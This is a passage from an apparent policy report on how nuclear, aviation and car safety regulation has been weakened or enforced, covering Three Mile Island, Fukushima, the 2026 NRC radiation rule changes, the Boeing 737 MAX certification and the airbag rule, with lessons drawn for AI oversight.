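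The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was not vigilant, even though it was separate from the agency that promoted nuclear power. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held and little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had made the same mistake, but no effective warning reached Three Mile Island. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the NRC had been too absorbed in licensing new plants to learn from the ones already running.

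The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then required better control rooms, more operator training and evacuation plans, and it expanded a programme that stationed its own inspectors at plants. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company with a reactor joined. Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at each plant watching the staff work, and INPO then graded the plant from 1 to 5. INPO kept its reports confidential, so managers had less reason to hide problems. But it disclosed the grades at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, where those with badly run plants heard their grades in front of their peers.

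INPO probably needed more than embarrassment to change how utilities behaved. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, required its members to belong to INPO and considered their grades when setting premiums. The NRC could also close a plant that ignored its peers. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how this worked at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO had detailed knowledge of the plant and criticised it for years, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down, which stopped it from earning money. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board blaming senior management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

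Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the end of the century. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. Together they still did not catch every problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had made that decision largely to save the owner money.

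A voluntary scheme can also take the place of binding rules. When Congress told the NRC in 1982 to address the training of plant staff, the NRC relied on INPO's accreditation instead of writing mandatory rules, until a federal court ruled in 1990 that the law required them. Anyone who proposes INPO as a model for AI, where companies signed a voluntary accord in 2026, therefore has to ask which insurer and which regulator would back such a scheme.

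### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out nearly all its electrical power. Three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people, and its July 2012 report called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

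Japan's main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the two, and the utilities knew far more about their plants than the agency did. The commission found that the utilities lobbied through their trade federation to delay or soften new rules, largely because they feared that a stricter standard would lead to lawsuits against existing plants or force those plants to close for upgrades. The regulators shared this fear, since admitting that a plant needed improvement would imply that they had been wrong to call it safe.

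As a result, TEPCO put off several precautions. By 2006 both the agency and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the plant was designed to withstand could cut off all power and damage the core. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used a government earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, compared with the 5.7 metres assumed in the plant's design. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method further and built nothing in the meantime. TEPCO did not give the agency the 15.7-metre figure until four days before the disaster. It had also postponed the final report of a wider earthquake review from 2009 to 2016, and the agency did not object.

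In the early 1990s, Japanese regulators decided that a long station blackout (a total loss of power) was so unlikely that operators need not plan for one, and asked the operators themselves to draft the justification. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of large areas of a site, with measures that included portable pumps and power supplies. The Japanese agency learned of the order but did not pass it on. The Diet's commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

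Seismologists disagreed about the forecast behind the 15.7-metre estimate. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, partly because it doubted the forecast was reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant. But TEPCO had cheaper options than a shutdown, such as making the rooms that held its backup generators and switchgear watertight. Another utility's plant at Onagawa, closer to the epicentre, faced a tsunami of similar height and shut down safely because its builders had insisted on higher ground.

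### The case that the rules are too strict

Opponents of these rules argue that nuclear regulation causes deaths by making a safe source of power too expensive to build. Our World in Data puts deaths from accidents and air pollution at about 25 per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, compared with 0.03 from nuclear power. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. Opponents can also point to Fukushima, where the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did. When Japan then closed its other reactors, electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that people used less heating as a result and more of them died in cold weather.

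The critics also argue that a regulator's incentives lead it to overregulate. The public blames it for accidents but not for plants that are never built, so it has strong reason to add requirements and little reason to remove them. *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), by the physicist Bernard Cohen, reports that as rules changed in the 1970s, plants came to need 41% more steel and 50% more piping, and builders often had to tear out finished work. Jack Devanney's *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) singles out the standard "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of Britain's ALARP. If a company finds a cheaper way to build a reactor, the regulator can decide that the company can now reasonably afford more protection, which eliminates the saving.

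Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020, *Joule*) broke down the costs of American nuclear plants built over five decades and attributed roughly 30% of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to safety requirements. More than half of the rise came from soft costs, such as engineering services and supervising workers. The two categories overlap, because inspectors and paperwork also need supervising. Labour productivity at recent plants was up to 13 times lower than the industry had assumed, and later plants of a given design cost more than the first.

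A share of 30% is large enough to matter, but poor construction management and other causes account for most of the increase. The timing also suggests that safety rules were not the whole explanation, since costs were already climbing before Three Mile Island. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1975 to 1978, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. South Korea, which repeatedly built a few standard designs, brought its costs down. None of this proves that every American rule was worth its cost, and a regulator could well find plenty of requirements to drop while keeping the cooling and blackout rules.

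### The 2025 executive order and the radiation rules

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations wholesale and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The NRC had until 23 November 2026 to finish the revision, and according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), it planned more than 20 new rules.

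The most contested part concerns low doses of radiation. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, starting from zero, so no dose is entirely safe. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that ALARA rests on this model and applies even to doses below the fixed limits. The order called the model flawed and told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA.

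The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in July 2026 with a proposal to replace the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) with a "graded approach", in which precautions become stricter at set doses as a worker nears the limit. The American Institute of Physics reports that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model would remain the basis of the rules. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, the proposal would be the largest revision of the NRC's radiation protection standards since 1991.

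The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denied lowering standards and told reporters that the exposure limits "are not changing" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, Associated Press). The limits stay the same, but the NRC would let workers exceed certain annual limits if their total exposure over several years stayed low enough, and would allow case-by-case variances from the limits for the public.

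ALARA also matters more than it may seem, because the fixed limits are loose by the standards of other hazards. The limit for a member of the public is 0.1 rem a year. Under LNT, one rem carries a risk of fatal cancer of roughly 1 in 2,000, so a person at the limit would face

$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} = \frac{1}{20{,}000} \text{ per year},$$

which is 50 times the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable. Actual doses near plants are far lower, and the NRC would keep a separate constraint on releases from them, though a revised one that is easier to meet. Its argument is that ALARA is subjective, that inspectors can enforce it inconsistently, and that reducing very small doses costs money without a measurable gain in safety.

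The NRC expects the change to save industry $9.53 million a year, and state regulators and itself about $950,000 more. That is very little for an industry in which one reactor can cost over $10 billion, unless the real savings lie in the design of new reactors, which the estimate may not capture. The harm needed to cancel the savings is also small. The NRC has valued the avoidance of one person-rem (one rem of dose to one person) at $5,200, so the change breaks even if total exposure rises by

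$$\frac{\$10.5 \text{ million}}{\$5{,}200} \approx 2{,}000 \text{ person-rem a year},$$

or about one extra death from cancer a year under LNT. Spread over 100,000 workers, this would be 0.02 rem each, against an annual limit of 5 rem.

Other changes had gone further by mid-November 2026:

| Change | Status | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Use of test data from Energy and War Department reactors | Final, October 2026 | The proof an applicant supplies |
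| Faster hearings for people who contest a licence | Final, October 2026 | The time for outside objections |
| Narrower reviews by the safety advisory committee | Direct final rule announced, November 2026 | Who checks the proof |
| Removal of ALARA | Proposed July 2026, final rule due in November | The accepted level of risk |
| Expiry date for the rule on aircraft impacts | Withdrawn after objections | Nothing so far |

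The rule on test data was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must still meet the NRC's own requirements and explain how their reactor differs from the one tested. However, the Energy Department has already removed from its rules the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Those rules also cover private reactors in its pilot programme, according to the American Institute of Physics, so some of the evidence that reaches the NRC will come from reactors built without the ALARA requirement.

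Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026) reports that most hearings should now finish in about a year and that the standards for a licence stay the same. Narrowing the advisory committee's work is potentially more serious, because Congress strengthened this committee after the Detroit dispute. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee would concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other significant safety issues. A reactor like the one near Detroit would still qualify, but a familiar design with a less obvious flaw might not.

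The NRC has also lost some of the independence it gained in 1974. The president dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. In a February 2026 letter to state radiation officials, the NRC confirmed that its rulemaking now falls under the executive order on regulatory review, so the White House examines its rules before publication. Objections can still change the NRC's plans. Morgan Lewis' *NRC confirms effective date of direct final rule adding conditional sunset dates* (2026) describes how, after receiving adverse comments, the NRC withdrew a plan to let its aircraft-impact requirements expire.

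Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators. The companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf conclude that governments are discarding tested safety principles to meet a timetable that reactors can't meet anyway. They also object that people near the plants would bear the added risk while the electricity went to data centres, and that AI companies now invest in the nuclear firms that would supply them.

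The NRC's text supports part of this, listing global competition in "energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence" among the reasons for urgent action. But the reformers' case is older than the AI boom, so AI seems to explain the urgency of the reforms better than the reforms themselves. A 2019 law ordered the licensing framework for advanced reactors that the NRC completed in March 2026 (American Nuclear Society, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026), and Congress passed another law to speed up licensing in 2024. Opponents of LNT had been petitioning the NRC for years. The reformers also want cheap low-carbon power and an industry that can compete abroad, and they would want both even without AI.

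The gap between safety standards for AI and nuclear power could close because reactor rules were loosened, partly because of AI's demand for electricity, while AI became no safer. Anyone comparing the two should therefore state which year's nuclear rules they are using. If ALARA were dropped between 2024 and 2027, a government's promise to regulate AI as strictly as reactors would commit it to less in 2027 than in 2024.

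### The dilution test

Fukushima meets the test most clearly. There was a baseline, because TEPCO's own engineers had calculated a higher wave and the American order was a stricter model for blackouts. The Diet's commission documented the utilities' lobbying, and the regulator allowed the delays. New evidence on the hazard supported more protection. The dispute about the earthquake forecast leaves some doubt about how high a wall TEPCO should have built, but it can't explain why the regulator let operators write the case against planning for a long blackout.

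The AEC's record is more mixed. Its refusal to reconsider small containments passes all three parts of the test, because Hanauer had proposed a stricter policy and Hendrie's written reply focused on how it would affect the industry. On emergency cooling, the AEC delayed a stricter rule for two and a half years, then adopted one under public pressure. The 1988 relaxation of that rule fails the test because experiments had shown that the old calculations were too pessimistic.

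If the final radiation rule follows the proposal, removing the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) will probably count as dilution. The stricter standard had applied for decades, and an executive order prompted the change. The third question is harder to answer because the NRC cites long experience of ALARA's costs. But in 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold (LNT) model of radiation risk, finding too little evidence for doing so. The largest study since then also supports keeping the model. Richardson and colleagues (2023), in the *BMJ*, followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States and found that cancer deaths rose with dose, even at low doses. The NRC still uses LNT, from which ALARA follows, and expects only modest savings from the change. Dropping ALARA might do little harm, but no new finding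 about radiation explains the decision.

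## Aviation: the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the FAA once had a legal duty to promote the industry it regulated, which Congress removed only in 1996. The FAA also relies on manufacturers' own employees to do most of the checking of their aircraft. For a long time this seemed to do no harm. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and only one passenger died in an accident. But two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed abroad in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

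The fullest account of what went wrong is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and it harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA. The criticism was bipartisan. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

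### How an aircraft gets its certificate

Before a manufacturer can sell a new airliner, it needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The company and the FAA agree on which regulations apply and how the company will show that the design meets each one. The company does the analyses and tests, and the FAA or someone acting for it decides whether the results show compliance. A separate group at the FAA decides how much training pilots will need. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

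In 2012 Boeing applied to certify the MAX by amending the original 737's 1967 certificate, rather than as a new aircraft. An amendment covers only the parts that have changed and whatever those changes affect, and the manufacturer can ask to skip newer rules that would be impractical to meet. Boeing asked not to install a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots see which of several warnings to deal with first. Such systems have been common in newly certified aircraft since 1982, but the FAA accepted that adding one to the 737 would be impractical and too expensive.

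People who know the process disagree about whether the MAX would have received closer scrutiny under a new certificate than under an amended one. A committee set up by the Transportation Secretary consulted a wide range of experts, who all said it would not have. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because amending the old certificate limited how thoroughly anyone studied the way pilots would cope with the aircraft's systems.

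### Why the FAA delegates, and the danger

The FAA has too few people to check everything in a modern airliner, and its engineers rarely know a system as well as the people who designed it. Like other aviation authorities around the world, it therefore delegates some checks to manufacturers. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and have its own engineers check anything new or critical to safety. In practice it delegated far more, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

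About 1,500 Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, acted for the FAA. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Those 79 included safety documents that the FAA had at first kept for itself, covering the software involved in both crashes.

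A change in 2005 had also weakened the representatives' ties to the FAA. Previously the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Afterwards Boeing chose and managed them, and their concerns usually went through Boeing's managers. This saved the FAA time, but the representatives still relied on Boeing for their pay. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the representatives, 39% of those who replied reported "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained about it. AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors create a similar dependence.

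### MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Because the 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on the fuselage that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

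Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 two senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS.

| | First design | After March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | High speed | High and low speed |
| What triggered it | A high angle of attack together with high g-force | A high angle of attack alone |
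| Furthest it could move the stabilizer each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The redesign removed a safeguard that had kept a broken vane from triggering MCAS by itself. MCAS could also act repeatedly. If the pilots used their switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and then pushed the nose down again if the vane still showed a high angle. Two movements that the pilots did not counter could take the stabilizer nearly to its limit.

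The FAA's rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe protects passengers only if the manufacturer recognises which failures would be catastrophic. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", meaning that it would reduce the margin of safety and increase the crew's workload. The FAA allows a major failure to occur up to once in 100,000 flight-hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and allows a single broken part to cause it.

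The classification depended on how fast pilots would react. Federal guidance assumes they will respond within four seconds. In November 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but kept the classification. A test pilot in a simulator should react faster than an airline crew facing several alarms at once, so Boeing had good reason to run more tests, even though one slow reaction doesn't prove that most crews would fail. Boeing did not even repeat its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful.

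### What pilots and regulators did not know

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed. In March 2016, hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA's training officials for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Transportation Committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

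Some of the FAA's ignorance was its own fault. Its test pilots knew about the redesign from taking part in the flights, but they didn't tell the other offices. The Department of Transportation Inspector General's audit *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

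At least four authorized representatives knew about the 10-second reaction, and none reported it because no rule required them to. Others questioned whether MCAS was vulnerable to a faulty sensor and whether pilots could cope if it kept activating. Colleagues explained these concerns away, and the FAA never heard about them. In 2017, Boeing found that an alert to warn pilots when the two vanes gave different readings did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines or the FAA.

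In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer, which saved the flight. The captain didn't mention this in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

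The FAA issued an emergency directive in November but deleted the draft's reference to MCAS. In December it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. That is one crash every two or three years if the fleet flew for 30 to 45 years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Most of the aircraft in the estimate had not been built yet, so the danger over a few months probably looked much smaller. But British nuclear inspectors would not accept a short period of exposure as a sufficient excuse.

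On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Another vane had failed, and MCAS had activated four times. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump on 12 March to argue that the MAX was safe, but the FAA grounded it the next day, and it stayed grounded for 20 months.

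### Commercial and political pressure

In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. Airbus had just launched the A320neo, which promised to use up to 15% less fuel, and that spring American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing then gave up its plan for a new aircraft, which would have cost about $10 billion, and updated the 737 instead, creating the MAX for about $3 billion.

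To win orders, Boeing promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote that the company would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to impose simulator training. The FAA had already accepted computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours.

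This was commercial pressure on a company, not political pressure on a standard. The evidence that Boeing influenced the FAA's judgement is thinner but still substantial. FAA specialists thought that debris from a burst engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, but their managers overruled them in Boeing's favour. In 2012 an FAA manager, Ali Bahrami, and a Boeing employee jointly led the committee that advised the FAA on reforming certification, and the FAA used the committee's advice to delegate more certification work to manufacturers. Bahrami then worked for the manufacturers' trade association before returning in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. In a survey of FAA safety staff after the crashes, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, so the figure may overstate the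 discontent.

Congress gave delegation its most direct political support. On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, President Trump signed the FAA Reauthorization Act, which large majorities of both parties had voted for. It required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a manufacturer's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation later showed that safety required a limit. The FAA therefore had to justify taking work back, whereas before it could choose to keep it. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing and its allies had helped shape these clauses, and that the FAA had warned during the drafting that they would not be in the best interest of safety. The law also created an office to improve the delegation programme and an expert panel to review it.

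### The 2020 law and its exception

By contrast, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Trump signed in December 2020, tightened oversight. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face fines. The FAA must also review the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates checks on a critical feature. If this last rule had applied to MCAS, the FAA would have had to examine Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

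Such a law depends on the agency that carries it out. Two months later, the DOT Office of Inspector General still doubted that the FAA could spot future high-risk problems at Boeing. The office's audit included 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. The leaders of the House Transportation Committee (2021) responded to the audit by pressing the FAA to implement the new law without delay.

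The 2020 law also required a modern crew-alerting system on any airliner that the FAA certified after 27 December 2022. Two versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, were going to miss the deadline. Boeing's chief executive suggested in 2022 that the company might cancel the 737-10, and Congress exempted both versions that December. Families of the crash victims objected. Boeing's supporters argued that pilots who switch between versions of the 737 are safer if the cockpits work alike. In return for the exemption, Congress required a third source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings, and airlines must eventually have both on every MAX. The FAA certified the 737-10 in October 2026 (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*).

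### Delegation after the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and not put back the four bolts that held it. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its factory workers, and listed the FAA's weak oversight as a contributing cause. The approved design was sound, but Boeing had failed to build the aircraft to it, so the type certificate was not at fault. In response, the FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 a month.

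The FAA had already withdrawn some of Boeing's authority. It took over issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022, although Boeing's employees kept many of their powers over design. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the two produced similar findings and that in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates again. By then the agency had raised the limit on MAX production to 47 a month.

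The trial was a reasonable way to decide. The FAA's argument that its inspectors can do more good earlier in production is plausible, since a final check may not reveal missing bolts behind a cabin wall. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing results, so those results show how its employees behave when closely watched. An expert panel created by the 2020 law had found in February 2024 that Boeing's managers had fewer opportunities than before to retaliate against employees who act for the FAA, but still had some.

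### The dilution test

The failure of MCAS does not count as dilution, because the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe stayed the same throughout. Boeing made an engineering error in misjudging the hazard, and it concealed information that could have exposed the mistake. Competition with Airbus explains the motive for both, but neither required a change in the rules.

The growth of delegation during the MAX's certification comes closer to showing that political pressure lowered safety standards. The FAA initially kept most of the certification tasks, so its later delegation to Boeing can be compared with that arrangement, and manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation for years. But no document shows that lobbying led the FAA to delegate the MCAS work, and a staff shortage could explain the decision equally well. The rudder cable is a stronger case because FAA specialists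 asked for a stricter design and their managers sided with Boeing, though the cable played no part in either crash.

The 2018 law meets all three conditions. The FAA previously had more freedom to keep work for itself instead of delegating it, Boeing helped write the clauses that restricted that freedom, and the evidence did not justify the change. The Inspector General had reported in 2015 that the FAA had no reliable way to decide how many staff it needed to oversee delegation, and that its inspectors often found paperwork errors instead of safety problems, although supporters of the law could point to American airlines' excellent safety record. The law can't have caused the crashes, because the FAA had certified the MAX 19 months before the law passed.

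The 2022 exemption also weakened a standard after open lobbying, and nobody had found that the older alerting system was safer than Congress had believed in 2020. This case is milder because Congress added other safety features and had never required the new system on MAX aircraft already in service. The FAA's decision to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again in 2026 probably isn't dilution. Boeing wanted the change and was trying to build more aircraft, but the FAA had ten months of comparisons to support its decision. That judgement would change if the FAA's records showed that its inspectors had been finding defects that Boeing's missed.

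## Cars: the airbag rule and driverless vehicles

American carmakers certify their own cars, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's approval before it could deliver any MAX. Cars also kill far more Americans than aircraft or reactors do. The longest dispute over a car safety rule, which ended with airbags in every car, is unusually well documented because President Nixon taped one of the lobbying meetings. Self-certification now applies to driverless cars too.

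### How carmakers certify their own cars

Before 1966 the federal government set almost no safety standards for private cars. In 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed car design for deaths that the industry blamed on drivers. General Motors (GM) hired detectives to investigate Nader's private life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. That summer both houses of Congress voted unanimously for what became the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. This history fits Wilson's view that strict safety laws usually need a campaigner or a scandal to pass.

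The Act requires safety standards to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms". Objective terms make self-certification workable, because a maker can run the specified test and know whether the car passes. According to its *OVSC Mission*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards by buying cars from ordinary dealers, so that makers can't supply specially prepared ones, and paying independent laboratories to test them. If a car fails, the agency investigates, and a maker that won't recall it eventually faces a public hearing and a formal ruling. NHTSA can also order a recall for a dangerous defect, even if the car meets every standard.

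This system catches only problems that the standards measure and that appear in the samples tested. The Japanese supplier Takata gave carmakers false test data on its airbag inflators for years, and inflators that burst have killed more than two dozen people in the United States. Unusual designs can also escape testing. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that a maker need not design a vehicle so that the agency can run its tests on it. That avoids banning a car merely because its design is new, but it also lets a company certify compliance that the government has no way to check.

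### The airbag rule in the Nixon White House

Standard 208, issued in 1967, required seat belts in all cars, but most people didn't wear them. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed "passive restraints", devices that protect people without their having to do anything. The two kinds were airbags and seat belts that closed automatically with the door. The dispute that followed produced about 60 official notices, by Justice White's count in the Supreme Court opinion *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983).

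| Date | President | What happened to the passive-restraint rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | Nixon | The department proposed it, then adopted it |
| 1971–72 | Nixon | The department moved the first deadline from August 1973 to August 1975 |
| 1974 | Gerald Ford | Congress gave itself a veto over such rules |
| 1975–76 | Gerald Ford | The department delayed it by a year, then suspended it |
| 1977 | Carter | The department reinstated it, for all cars by the 1984 model year |
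| 1981 | Reagan | NHTSA delayed it, then repealed it |
| 1984 | Reagan | The department reinstated it, for all cars by the 1990 model year, with an escape clause |
| 1991 | George H. W. Bush | Congress required airbags, in all cars by the 1998 model year |

The first delay began with an Oval Office meeting on 27 April 1971 between Nixon and the two men who ran Ford Motor Company, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca. The rule then required cars built after August 1973 to protect people in a 30-mph head-on crash whether or not they wore belts. Nixon told them that his views were "extremely pro-business" and that he thought safety problems were greatly exaggerated. Henry Ford warned that federal rules would raise the price of the Pinto, then $1,919, by about half within three years, and that buyers would turn to imports. In the transcript published with PBS's *Rollover*, Iacocca put the extra cost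 of the coming safety equipment at $250 a car, five times the figure he attributed to NHTSA's head.

Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) reproduces the White House papers from the following months. Three days after the meeting, Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman telephoned the Transportation Secretary, John Volpe, who supported the rule. Ehrlichman said the president wanted it suspended because the companies had persuaded him that it was a bad idea and because they were "basically our friends". Volpe called this a mistake but complied. According to a White House memo of the same day, GM and Chrysler had objections but had agreed to the rule, while Ford and American Motors strongly opposed it.

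Nixon and Ehrlichman also talked about campaign contributions and Henry Ford II that same afternoon, according to the log in Miller Center's *Secret White House Tapes*. Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon wanted an aide to "hit up the Ford people for a political contribution". Neither source proves a bargain, but even without one there is evidence that Nixon decided the rule's fate. Ehrlichman wrote in May that carmakers should know the president himself had ordered the reconsideration and its result.

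By September the department had a revised rule with a later deadline. Volpe, worried about criticism, asked to bring the deadline forward by a year. The heads of the car companies told the White House that the earlier date was "entirely acceptable" and promised to say in public that they would have preferred a later one. Anyone judging the industry's influence by its public statements would have thought the industry had lost.

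### Delays, repeal and *State Farm*

Until August 1975, the revised rule let carmakers instead install an "ignition interlock", which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Ford had promoted this device as an alternative to airbags, according to Mother Jones (1977). Most carmakers chose it, and drivers hated it. This time the pressure came from voters, and in 1974 Congress weakened the rule by banning any standard that relied on interlocks or continuous seat-belt buzzers.

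In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist them as it had resisted the interlock. He proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and restored the requirement within months.

In February 1981 Reagan's Transportation Secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the question, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA repealed the requirement that October. In 1977 it had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and nearly all of these belts would be easy to detach permanently. NHTSA said it could no longer predict that the rule would make many more people use belts, and it did not want to impose a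 cost of about $1 billion for such an uncertain benefit.

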